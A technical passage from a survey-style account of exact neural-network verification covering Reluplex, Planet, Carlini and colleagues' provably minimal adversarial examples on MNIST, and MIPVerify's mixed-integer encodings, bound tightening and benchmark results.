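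An experiment by Ehlers gives the clearest evidence that bounds matter. He trained a small network to predict whether two vehicles would collide and generated 500 robustness queries, with a limit of one hour each. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on the plain encodings. When he added Planet's linear constraints to the same queries, both solvers improved greatly. Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases. The solvers themselves had not changed, so the gain came from the added constraints.

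Reluplex differed from the general solvers in its lazy treatment of ReLUs, its bound tightening and, except in Gurobi's case, its arithmetic. Katz and colleagues report that bound tightening "proved extremely useful", but their published times don't show how much time each of these differences saved.

Planet was also too slow for images, despite its better bounds. Ehlers trained a digit classifier with 18 ReLUs and 48 max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, and used Planet to check whether changing a particular image of a 3 could make the network classify it as a 4. He kept the pixels near the border fixed and let every other pixel change by up to 8% of the intensity range. Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that no such change would produce a 4. When he raised the limit to 12%, Planet ran for four hours without an answer. Its log contained long conflicts, each of which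 excludes very few patterns.

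## The first provably minimal adversarial examples for handwritten digits

Katz and colleagues had run Reluplex at fixed radii on networks with five inputs. In the same year, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used it on images to find adversarial examples and prove that no closer ones exist. They call these ground-truth adversarial examples. They first titled the paper *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* and later renamed it *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*.

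They wanted a test of defences that new attacks couldn't overturn. Published defences kept failing after their paper. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obscuring the slope that attacks follow. The adversarial examples still existed, and attacks designed to work around the missing slope could find them. An exact verifier doesn't follow the slope, so obscuring it can't hide adversarial examples from the verifier.

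### From an attack's result to a proof

Each run starts with an image, a wrong label chosen as the target, and an adversarial example that an attack has already found for that target. Carlini and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for an input x' that minimises

d(x, x') + c·g(x').

Here d is the distance from the original image x, c is a constant, and g is how far the target label's score is behind the highest other score. If the target scores 2 and the best other label scores 5, g is 3. Once the target is ahead, g is zero and the attack only has to reduce the distance. Because the attack lowers the objective in small steps, it can stop at an adversarial example that isn't the closest, as it did at −0.4 in the two-ReLU example.

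A binary search then narrows the interval between zero and the distance to the adversarial example found by the attack. At each midpoint, Reluplex checks whether any image within that distance receives the target label. The search stops once the interval is no wider than 0.001 and returns its upper end, along with the last adversarial example found.

The examples are therefore minimal to within 0.001. In the L-infinity norm, this is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, where neighbouring levels are 1/255 (about 0.004) apart. Each example is also minimal only for its chosen target label. The minimum adversarial distortion of a digit image is the smallest of the distances for the nine wrong labels, whereas the published averages include all nine.

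The number of Reluplex calls depends on the starting distance. On an ordinarily trained network, the attack's examples were on average 0.063 away in the L-infinity norm. Halving 0.063 six times gives just under 0.001, so a run from that distance needs 6 calls. In the L1 norm, the average distance was 7.551, which needs 13 calls.

Carlini and colleagues recommend starting the search from the smallest distance possible, because each solver call takes a long time. But doubling the starting distance adds only one call, so a much weaker attack would have lengthened the search only slightly. The main difficulty is the individual calls, especially those at radii just below the answer.

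### The network and the images

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel greyscale. Carlini and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs each, 72 in all, and about 20,000 weights. It classified 97% of digits correctly.

They arbitrarily selected ten test images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other digits, which makes 90 runs. They did this in both norms on each of two networks, one trained normally and one trained to resist attacks, for a total of 360 runs.

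The ACAS Xu networks had more than four times as many ReLUs (300), but only five inputs, while an image has 784. The additional inputs make the pre-activation bounds much looser. With interval arithmetic, the width of the range of values entering a first-layer unit is 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If those weights average 0.05 in size and the radius ε is 0.04, the range is 0.02 wide with five inputs and about 3.1 wide with 784. The wider range is much more likely to include zero, which leaves the ReLU unstable.

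### Writing the L1 norm with ReLUs

The original Reluplex program handled only the L-infinity norm. The L1 norm is a sum of absolute values, and Carlini and colleagues noticed that a ReLU can compute an absolute value:

|x| = max(x, −x) = ReLU(2x) − x.

For x = 3 this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3. The formula is a special case of max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y, which can also encode max-pooling units, although the experiments didn't include any.

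The encoding measures L1 distances without changing Reluplex's code, but it needs one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, which brings the total to 856 with the network's own 72. The ReLU for a completely black pixel doesn't make verification harder, because the pixel can only become brighter, so the sign of its change is known and the ReLU is stable. But a grey pixel can become brighter or darker, so its ReLU is unstable at any radius.

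These extra ReLUs weren't necessary, because linear constraints alone can express an L1 limit. For each pixel's change v, one can add a variable t with t ≥ v and t ≥ −v, then require the t's to sum to at most the radius. Each t is at least |v|, so the total change can't exceed the radius, and any allowed change satisfies the constraints with t = |v|. This version makes the tableau larger but adds no ReLUs to split on, so some of the slowness of the L1 runs may come from the ReLU encoding rather than the norm itself.

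### Which runs finished

Carlini and colleagues completed 189 of the 360 runs. The distances in the table below are averages over the completed runs. "Reduction" is the percentage by which the search's distance was shorter than the attack's, calculated for each run and then averaged.

| Network and norm | Completed runs | Attack's distance | Minimum distance | Reduction, completed runs | Reduction, all 90 runs |
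|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% | 4.5% |

When a run timed out, they recorded the upper end of the interval at that moment, which is an upper bound on the minimum but is not proven to be close to it. If Reluplex had not yet found an example closer than the attack's, they recorded a reduction of zero, regardless of the true minimum.

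The averages over all 90 runs are hard to interpret. On the ordinary network in the L-infinity norm, the average was 6.0% over all runs and 11.6% over the 38 that completed, so it was only about 1.9% over the 52 that timed out. Reluplex probably stopped before it could find closer examples in those cases, though the attack may have been nearly optimal.

Averages over only the completed runs have a different problem, because those runs were not a random sample. On the ordinary network in the L-infinity norm, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the completed runs, and the published averages imply about 0.078 in the others. In the L1 norm, the averages were 1.94 and about 7.95. Reluplex mostly finished when an adversarial example was nearby and the search region was small. The average minimum of 0.038 is therefore probably too low for the full set of 90, and the completed runs don't show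 whether the attack comes as close to the minimum at larger distances.

Six L1 runs finished on the ordinary network, and Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion about attacks from them. They report neither the time limit nor the running times, so the number of completed runs is the only published measure of how hard the queries were.

### How close the attack came to the minimum

On both networks, the minimum L-infinity distance was on average about 12% shorter than the distance the attack found. The search's tolerance of 0.001 is too small to explain this gap, since it is less than 3% of even the smaller average minimum, 0.038.

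The runs behind this average varied widely. In many, Carlini and colleagues found an adversarial example 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the best one from an iterative attack. They attribute this to local minima, where every small step makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. To check, they moved the attack's starting point slightly from the original image towards the known closest example. The attack then reached that example much more often.

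If the attack did poorly on an image for one target label, it often did poorly for other targets too. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the closest adversarial examples were 21% to 47% nearer to the original image than the attack's. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at the original image led away from the closest example for most of the targets.

An attack that overshoots by 13% on average may be good enough to compare two networks over many images, but it is much less useful for a claim about a single image. If the gap is 40%, an image whose nearest known adversarial example is at distance 0.1 actually has one at 0.06.

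Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They knew of only one similar earlier evaluation, by Carlini and colleagues. They took about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and trained nine small networks for each. For every image they ran seven attacks, one of which only added random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example any of them found. They then computed the true minimum distance with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

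The best of the seven attacks was on average 4.1% above the minimum on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. Two differences from the 2017 experiment probably help explain the smaller gap. Marro and Lombardi used several attacks, which can compensate for each other's failures, and they accepted any wrong label, so an attack that got stuck on the way to one label could still succeed with another. They also found that the attacks' distances increased almost linearly with the true minimum, so one could correct for most of the overshoot.

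The experiment still took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. A faster version of the seven attacks was nearly as accurate and ran in about eight hours on a single desktop machine. MIPVerify also failed to establish the minimum for about 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples. Marro and Lombardi excluded these examples, so their averages may have the same kind of bias as those from 2017.

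### Measuring a defence

The second network had undergone adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Carlini and colleagues followed Madry and colleagues' version, which generates the examples with a strong iterative attack. It was unclear whether such training made networks more robust in general or only against the attacks known at the time.

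To answer it, they compared the 35 combinations of image and target label for which the L-infinity search had finished on both networks. The average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (They report a 423% improvement, but that is the ratio of the two averages, and the increase is 323%.) To their knowledge, this was the first proof that a defence had increased robustness.

An exact minimum doesn't depend on any particular attack, so it would not have risen if training had only blocked the attack used to generate the examples. The gap between the Carlini-Wagner attack's distance and the minimum was 12.3% on the ordinary network and 11.2% on the adversarially trained one. This gap would also have widened if training had made the Carlini-Wagner attack less effective without making the network equally robust.

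In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example was closer to the original input after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average. Carlini and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a defence on many inputs, but leave open how to choose a representative set.

The factor of 4.2 may also be too high for the images as a whole, because the 35 shared cases exclude most of those in which the ordinary network's adversarial examples were far away. The attack's distances, which are available for all 90 cases, rose about 4.3 times on the shared cases but about 3.5 times on the full set, from 0.063 to 0.219, which is still a large improvement.

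Reluplex also finished far more often on the adversarially trained network, on 81 runs instead of 38 in the L-infinity norm and 64 instead of 6 in L1. This surprised Carlini and colleagues because the distances were larger. They could not explain it, but they ruled out the possibility that fewer ReLUs changed state between the original image and the adversarial example.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) later got a contrasting result in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, where they also used a binary search to measure the robustness of networks with and without adversarial training. On fully connected networks for digits, photographs and traffic signs, adversarial training improved robustness but generally made verification require more computation. They used different networks and newer verifiers, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but adversarial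 training clearly doesn't make every network easier to verify.

### What a small network can show about a defence

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for the networks and images they tested, but they believe such tests give some intuition about how well an attack or defence works. A training method can be applied to networks of many sizes, and testing it on a small one is enough to show whether it works only by obscuring the gradients that attacks follow. If it does, the adversarial examples that attacks find will be farther from the original images, but the exact minimum distance will stay roughly the same. An evaluation that used only known attacks on a large network could miss this.

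The objection is that the proof covers only one set of weights. A larger network trained in the same way has different weights, and its closest adversarial examples could be at any distance. The effect of the training may also depend on the network's size. Carlini and colleagues cite Madry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can be effective against strong attacks when a network has enough capacity. A defence that fails on a network with 72 ReLUs could therefore succeed on a large one, or the reverse.

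The objection is decisive if the aim is to guarantee that a large network is safe, because that requires verifying the network itself. It matters less for research on defences, where an exact result on a small network can show that a method improves real robustness in at least some cases. Still, the networks used in such tests can be far from realistic. Marro and Lombardi kept theirs to between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters because larger and deeper networks slow the solver, and even with ordinary training they classified only 48% to 56% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

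### The "ground-truth attack" and its reputation for slowness

Surveys soon listed the method as an attack. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), for example, calls it the "Ground-Truth Attack". The name is slightly misleading, because the method needs a starting point from another attack and uses most of its computation to prove that no closer adversarial examples exist.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, use the same name and call it the first serious work to calculate the exact robustness of classifiers, but say its reliance on an SMT solver makes it "slow and not scalable to large networks". They offer no measurements of their own, but the 2017 results support the criticism. With only 72 ReLUs in the network, Reluplex failed to finish 52 of the 90 L-infinity runs on the ordinary network and 84 of the 90 L1 runs.

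The SMT solver is only part of the reason the search is slow. Bosman and colleagues ran their search on 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks with a newer verifier based on branch and bound, which divides a problem into smaller ones and discards those it can rule out. They tested radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour per query. A standard binary search over these 200 values should need at most 8 queries, but theirs needed 12.7 on average because some queries ran out of time or memory and the search had to try other radii. Each image took about 10,000 seconds of processor time on average, or nearly three hours.

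Bosman and colleagues reduced the average time per image from about 9,800 seconds to 6,700 by running queries at two radii at once, although this used more processor time in total. If the query at the larger radius proves robustness first, or the query at the smaller radius finds an adversarial example first, the other can stop.

Xu and colleagues credit two later works with making the ground-truth attack more efficient. Tjeng and colleagues (2017) replaced the SMT solver with a mixed-integer one. Kai Xiao, Tjeng, Shafiullah and Madry changed how the network is trained, in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018). Neither work speeds up Reluplex itself.

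## A mixed-integer verifier with tighter bounds: Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake

Nearly half of Carlini and colleagues' runs with Reluplex had timed out, on networks with only 72 ReLUs. In the same year, 2017, Tjeng and colleagues posted a preprint about MIPVerify, and the final version appeared in 2019. MIPVerify writes the whole query as one mixed-integer linear program and passes it to Gurobi, the commercial solver that had failed on five of eight queries in Katz and colleagues' comparison. Tjeng and colleagues got much further with Gurobi by giving it tighter constraints, and the largest network they tested has 107,496 ReLUs.

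### Encoding a ReLU

Take an unstable ReLU with input z, output h and pre-activation bounds l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. MIPVerify adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≥ 0

If a = 0, the third and fourth constraints force h to be 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive, and the first reduces to the known bound z ≥ l. If a = 1, the first and second constraints force h to equal z. The fourth then requires z ≥ 0, so the ReLU is active, and the third reduces to the known bound z ≤ u. The solver therefore can't pick the wrong state. If z = −0.1, for example, choosing a = 1 would require h to be both −0.1 and at least 0.

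Replacing l by −M and u by M turns these constraints into the encoding with one large constant M described at the start. A stable ReLU doesn't need the variable a, because it reduces to either h = z or h = 0, and both are linear.

The condition that the network gives a wrong label also needs binary variables. An input is adversarial if the highest score among the wrong labels exceeds the correct label's score, and this maximum is not a linear function of the scores. MIPVerify gives each wrong label a binary variable, requires exactly one of these variables to be 1, and adds constraints that make the maximum equal the score of the label whose variable is 1. The same encoding handles max-pooling units.

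### Minimising the distance in one run

MIPVerify can minimise the distance directly, whereas Carlini and colleagues had to call Reluplex repeatedly, at one radius after another. For the L-infinity norm, it adds one variable e, which must be at least as large as the increase or decrease in every pixel. Gurobi then minimises e. For the L1 norm, MIPVerify uses the linear encoding described earlier, with one extra variable per pixel instead of one extra ReLU, and minimises the sum of those variables. It can also minimise the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, but this makes the objective quadratic.

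During the search, Gurobi keeps the closest adversarial example it has found. In each branch it solves a relaxed problem, in which every undecided a may take any value between 0 and 1. The minimum distance in the relaxed problem is a lower bound for the branch. If that bound is no smaller than the distance to the closest example so far, Gurobi drops the branch.

For example, the two-ReLU network from the beginning computes h1 = max(0, x − 0.2) and h2 = max(0, −x − 0.1), and its label flips when 2·h1 + h2 reaches 0.3. An attack had found an adversarial example at distance 0.4, so the verifier only needs to search inputs between −0.4 and 0.4.

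1. With both ReLUs relaxed, the linear program allows h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 0.15 at x = 0. This gives an output of 0.35, so the lower bound on the distance is 0.
2. With h1 active, x is at least 0.2, which makes h2 inactive. The closest solution is x = 0.35.
3. With h1 inactive and h2 still relaxed, the closest solution is x = −0.4. This is farther than 0.35, so the branch is finished without a split on h2.

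Solving three linear programs proves that the minimum is exactly 0.35. The binary search in the earlier example used four queries and only narrowed the minimum to between 0.325 and 0.35.

The example also relies on the attack's distance of 0.4 to limit the region. Without a limit, the bounds l and u would have to hold for every valid input and would be much looser. An attack is therefore useful to an exact verifier even when the distance it finds is far above the minimum.

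### Why the bounds decide the speed

Any valid l and u give the same correct solutions, but their values greatly affect the relaxed problem. For example, the ReLU with bounds (−0.25, 0.05) from the two-ReLU network at radius 0.15 has a true output of 0 when its input z is 0. The relaxed constraints are h ≤ 0.25(1 − a) and h ≤ 0.05a. The first limit falls as a grows and the second rises, so h can be largest where they meet, at a = 0.833, where it reaches about 0.042.

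If we replace both bounds with M = 0.25, the larger of the two in absolute value, the limits become 0.25(1 − a) and 0.25a. These meet at a = 0.5, so h can reach 0.125. The relaxed problem now allows an error three times as large, although only u changed.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that, with the true bounds, the relaxed constraints describe the same triangle that Ehlers had used in Planet. This triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u.

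Such errors add up across a network. At radius 0.3, the two ReLUs in the example have bounds (−0.5, 0.1) and (−0.4, 0.2). With these bounds, the relaxed problem allows an output of at most 0.2 for any x, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so one linear program proves robustness and the solver doesn't have to split. With M = 0.5 for the first ReLU and M = 0.4 for the second, the relaxed problem allows an output of 0.6, and the solver has to split. Even interval arithmetic gives a tighter bound of 0.4.

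This probably explains most of Gurobi's poor performance against Reluplex. In an appendix, Katz and colleagues list the constraints they gave Gurobi. Each ReLU has two Boolean variables, "on" and "off", which must add up to 1, and a single constant M that they describe only as very large. If M is 1,000, the relaxed problem allows any output up to 500 at z = 0. The lower bound on the output is loose too. Their encoding requires h ≥ z only when "off" is exactly 0, and at z = 1 a value of 0.001 for "off" already allows an output of 0. MIPVerify requires h ≥ z in every case.

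With constraints this loose, Gurobi, like the general SMT solvers, can rule out very little until it has fixed most of the ReLUs. Katz and colleagues don't explain Gurobi's failures, but they observed that it timed out whenever it needed case splits, which fits this account. Gurobi may have tightened some of the constants itself before it started.

The queries also differed. Katz and colleagues asked whether any input could push an output above a constant, while Tjeng and colleagues mostly checked small regions around individual images. They tested MIPVerify only on image classifiers, so their results don't show how well it would have worked on the aircraft networks.

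### Computing the bounds

Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Interval arithmetic is fast, but its bounds become looser with every layer because it treats the units of the previous layer as independent. Linear programming with the triangle relaxation, as in Planet, gives tighter bounds but requires solving two programs per unit, and a network may have thousands of units.

MIPVerify combines the two methods in what Tjeng and colleagues call progressive bounds tightening. It starts with interval arithmetic, which may prove that a ReLU's input is never positive, so the ReLU is inactive, or never negative, so it is active. Tighter bounds would make no difference in either case, so MIPVerify runs linear programs only for ReLUs whose input could still be positive or negative. It computes the upper bound first and skips the lower one if the upper bound is zero or less. It never runs linear programs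 in the first layer, because pixels vary independently and interval arithmetic is already exact there.

For example, suppose the two-ReLU network had a second-layer ReLU with input 2·h1 + h2 − 0.3. At radius 0.3, interval arithmetic puts this input between −0.3 and 0.1, so its sign is undecided. The linear program lowers the upper bound to −0.1, so the ReLU is inactive and the solver doesn't need a variable for it.

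Some earlier verifiers solved a separate mixed-integer program for each bound. This gives the best possible bounds if the solver finishes, but the time can grow exponentially in deep layers. Tjeng and colleagues note that stopping the solver early still gives a valid bound, but their experiments used nothing more complex than linear programs to compute bounds.

MIPVerify computes its bounds only over the allowed perturbations of the image being checked. Computing them once for all valid images and reusing them would save work on each image but leave far more ReLUs unstable, because each pixel would then have a range of 1 instead of, for example, at most 0.2 when it may change by 0.1.

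MIPVerify also uses the bounds on the output scores to rule out wrong labels. If the correct label's score is always at least 4 and the score for "7" is never more than 2, no allowed change can make the network answer "7", so MIPVerify drops that label and its 0-or-1 variable from the query. If it can drop all nine wrong labels for a digit, the image is robust and no search is needed.

### How much each improvement contributed

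Tjeng and colleagues measured these improvements by removing them one at a time. They used a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be robust on MNIST, and computed its adversarial accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. In the table, "bounds" is the average time per image spent computing bounds, "search" is the time Gurobi spent on the final problem, and "nodes" is the average number of linear programs in the search.

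| Removed | Bounds (s) | Search (s) | Total (s) | Nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Restricted input region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| Separate l and u for each ReLU | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3% |

Without progressive tightening, MIPVerify solves linear programs for every ReLU from the start. This roughly doubles the total time, but the search visits the same number of nodes because the extra work only tightens bounds on ReLUs whose state was already known.

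Removing the restricted region reduces the time needed to compute bounds for each image, because most of the work is done once in advance. That work took 3,593 seconds, or about 0.36 seconds per image over the 10,000 test images, but the search took about 700 times longer.

In the last row, where M replaces both bounds, the total time rose by a factor of 1,300, and 97% of that total went into computing bounds rather than into the search. Tjeng and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely reason is that the linear programs that compute the bounds contain the same ReLU constraints. Loose constraints in one layer then give loose bounds in the next, and more ReLUs need linear programs. The M in this test was still a bound computed separately for each ReLU, so the arbitrary constant in Katz and colleagues' encoding was probably worse.

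The ablation also serves as an indirect comparison with four earlier mixed-integer verifiers, none of which had public code. According to Tjeng and colleagues, none of the four used progressive tightening or the restricted region, and only one used separate bounds. Based on the ablation's results for one network, they expect MIPVerify to be several orders of magnitude faster than three of the verifiers and at least ten times faster than the fourth, but they did not measure the speed of those tools.

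MIPVerify's performance also depends on the solver it uses. On the same network, Tjeng and colleagues found that the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 18.9 and 35.8 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for Gurobi. Both open-source solvers left some images unresolved, and GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### The speed comparison with Reluplex

Tjeng and colleagues claim that MIPVerify finds minimum adversarial distortions two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They didn't run Reluplex themselves. The times come from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, who used Reluplex as a baseline for their own incomplete verifiers. They measured the average time per image on two small MNIST networks, in the L-infinity norm, for three choices of target label:

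| Target label | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely | 134 seconds | 4.7 hours |
| Random | 38 seconds | 11.6 hours |
| Least likely | 360 seconds | 12.6 hours |

Weng and colleagues label these tiny networks 2 × [20] and 3 × [20], where 20 is the number of units per hidden layer. They include the output layer in the layer count, so the networks have one and two hidden layers, or 20 and 40 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues use the same labels for networks with two and three hidden layers, or 40 and 60 ReLUs. On either count, adding a layer of 20 ReLUs made Reluplex between 126 and 1,100 times slower.

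The two sets of times come from different machines. Weng and colleagues ran everything on a single thread of a 2.0 GHz Xeon processor, while Tjeng and colleagues had eight virtual processors at 2.2 GHz. If Gurobi used all eight perfectly, the hardware would account for a factor of about nine, reducing a hundredfold speed-up to about elevenfold and a thousandfold one to about 110-fold. Solvers rarely divide a search that evenly, so the true correction is probably smaller.

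Part of the remaining gap may come from how each tool was used. Weng and colleagues describe Reluplex as finding the minimum distortion by repeatedly narrowing the radius, so each of its times presumably covers several queries, while MIPVerify needs one optimisation. This is an advantage for anyone who wants the minimum distortion, but the speed ratio might be lower for a single yes-or-no query.

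The claim of a large speed-up therefore still holds for networks with at most 60 ReLUs, though the exact size of the speed-up is uncertain. Weng and colleagues found Reluplex feasible on MNIST only for networks with fewer than 100 units, so nobody could have measured the speed-up on the larger networks that MIPVerify handled.

The same experiments show how far approximate guarantees fall short of exact answers. On the smaller network with a random target label, the average minimum distortion was 0.078. The best incomplete method, which used linear programs with triangles for every layer, guaranteed only 0.032, or 41% of the true value. On the larger network it guaranteed 0.025 out of 0.068, or 36%. MIPVerify's search starts from relaxed problems of much the same kind, so the case splits account for most of the difference. The incomplete method was faster than the exact search, taking about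 two seconds per image on the smaller network and seven on the larger one. Weng and colleagues' own faster method took a few milliseconds and gave almost the same guarantees.

The attack in Weng and colleagues' table overshot the minimum too, by 4% on the smaller network and 19% on the larger one.

### Exact adversarial accuracy on MNIST

For the robustly trained network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each of the 10,000 MNIST test images had an adversarial example within a radius of 0.1. They found one for 4.38% of the images and proved the rest robust, so the adversarial accuracy is exactly 95.62%. They describe this as the first exact figure for an MNIST classifier under L-infinity perturbations. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% of images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

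The best earlier bounds on the error were 4.11% and 5.82%. The lower bound came from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated steps along the slope and returns to the allowed region whenever it leaves it. The upper bound came from an incomplete verifier. MIPVerify therefore found adversarial examples for 27 images that the attack had missed and proved the robustness of 144 images that the incomplete verifier had been unable to verify.

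PGD missed more adversarial examples on networks trained for larger radii. At a radius of 0.4, on a network of the same shape, it found adversarial examples for 39.22% of the images, but 48.98% had them, so it missed almost a thousand vulnerable images. It was much more likely to miss when the closest adversarial example lay near the edge of the allowed region. Tjeng and colleagues suggest this is because PGD starts from a random point, and fewer starting points lead to an adversarial example when the only ones are far from the original image. They used a single random start in this analysis, and more starts would probably have found some of the missing examples.

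They add that this suggests a way to make a network look robust when it isn't. One could train it so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the radius at which others will test it. An exact verifier with enough time would find the many examples that an attack would miss.

Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on the eight processors, roughly as long as training the network on one graphics processor. Images can be checked independently, so adding machines would reduce the time almost in proportion.

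### Unstable ReLUs and running time

The times below are for six of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified. Certified training minimises a proven upper limit on the network's worst-case loss, and the networks in the table use two versions of it, one based on linear programming and the other on semidefinite programming. Where the adversarial error is a range, the verifier timed out on some images after 20 minutes.

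| Network | Radius | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels dropped | Seconds per image | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified (linear) | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.38% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 | 4.21–7.21% |
| Large convolutional, certified (linear) | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 | 2.73–2.74% |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 9.74% |
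| One layer of 500, certified (semidefinite) | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 | 14.36–30.81% |
| Residual, certified (linear), CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 | 77.29–77.60% |

The first two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their training. One has 121 unstable ReLUs on average and takes 3.5 seconds per image; the other has 546 and takes 136 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, though it is closer to a factor of 39. The total number of ReLUs can't explain this gap, or why the network with 500 ReLUs was the slowest of the six.

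Unstable ReLUs only partly explain the solving times. The residual network has 1,906 of them but needs just 15 seconds per image, less than the adversarially trained network with 546. It helps that MIPVerify could rule out about seven of the nine wrong labels on the residual network before the search, compared with three on the adversarially trained one. It could rule out none on the slowest network. Tjeng and colleagues say that solving time is related to both counts, but there are too few networks to separate the two effects, and the networks also differ in depth and dataset.

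Even with 121 unstable ReLUs, trying every pattern would be infeasible, since there are 2^121 patterns, or about 3 × 10^36. But on the first network in the table, Gurobi settled more than 95% of the images without a case split, and its largest search visited 1,387 nodes. On the adversarially trained network with the same architecture, half the images also needed no split, but the slowest 1% each needed more than 20,000 nodes. The difficulty is concentrated in a small number of images, so few runs took close to the average of 136 seconds.

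### What the large networks had in common

The largest network Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs and was trained to be robust at the same radius they used for verification. The only ordinarily trained networks they report are the two in the comparison with Reluplex, which had at most 60 ReLUs. All the others had some form of robust training. Their results therefore don't show that MIPVerify can verify an ordinary network with thousands of ReLUs.

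Robust training helps because it pushes ReLU inputs away from zero within the allowed region. The effect can end abruptly at the training radius. On the first network in the table, which was trained for a radius of 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the radius passed 0.102. On two other networks, it rose more gradually.

On the residual network, MIPVerify timed out for only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 test images, or about 31 out of 10,000. But this network misclassifies 72.93% of the images even without perturbation, and for those there is nothing to prove. The 31 unresolved images are about 1.1% of the ones it classifies correctly, which is still a small share. MIPVerify proved a little over 22% of all the test images robust.

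MIPVerify did worst on the network with one layer of 500 ReLUs, where it timed out on about a sixth of the images. The incomplete verifier designed for that network's training method found proofs for 372 of these, so an exact verifier with a time limit isn't always the better choice. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many of the network's weights were close to zero. Setting the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero cut the average time from 312 seconds to 70 and the share of time-outs from 16.5% to 3.2%. The error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. However, proofs about the altered network don't necessarily hold for the original. Xiao and colleagues later applied the same idea during training.

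### Tighter constraints for weighted sums

The triangle is the tightest convex approximation of a ReLU when only the bounds l and u on its input z are known. In a network, much more is known, because z is a weighted sum of other values that have their own bounds. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are not the tightest possible in this case.

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give an example in which two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and z = x1 + x2 − 1.5, so z lies between −1.5 and 0.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, z is −0.5, so the true output is 0. But with a = 0.5, the relaxed constraints h ≤ −0.5 + 0.75 and h ≤ 0.25 allow an output of 0.25.

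The missing information is that x1 can't exceed 1. If the ReLU is active, its output x1 + x2 − 1.5 is therefore at most x2 − 0.5. If it is inactive, its output is 0, which is at most x2. The constraint h ≤ x2 − 0.5a covers both cases. At x2 = 0, it forces both h and a to be 0, which is correct.

The error can become very large as the number of inputs grows. Anderson and colleagues consider a ReLU that adds up an even number of inputs, n, each between −γ and γ. If half the inputs are at γ and half at −γ, the sum and the true output are both 0, but the relaxed constraints allow an output of γn/2. For 784 pixels that may each change by 0.1, this is 39.2. The tightest convex approximation would allow only 0 at this point. The usual constraints are looser because they depend only on the sum, not on the individual inputs.

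One known remedy is to give each ReLU its own copy of all its inputs. This yields the tightest possible relaxation for a single ReLU, but a layer of 500 ReLUs that receives 500 values then needs about 250,000 continuous variables instead of 500. Anderson and colleagues report that this formulation also performs poorly in practice.

They found constraints that are equally tight and need no extra variables. Each constraint either keeps an input's actual value, as with x2 above, or substitutes its most favourable bound, as with x1. Every combination of these choices gives a valid constraint, so a ReLU with n inputs has up to 2^n of them. A solver can't list them all for a layer with hundreds of inputs, so it first solves the relaxed problem with the usual constraints and then looks for a constraint that the solution violates. This search takes time proportional to n, because the solver can consider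 each input separately and take whichever option gives the smaller limit. It then adds the violated constraint and solves again.

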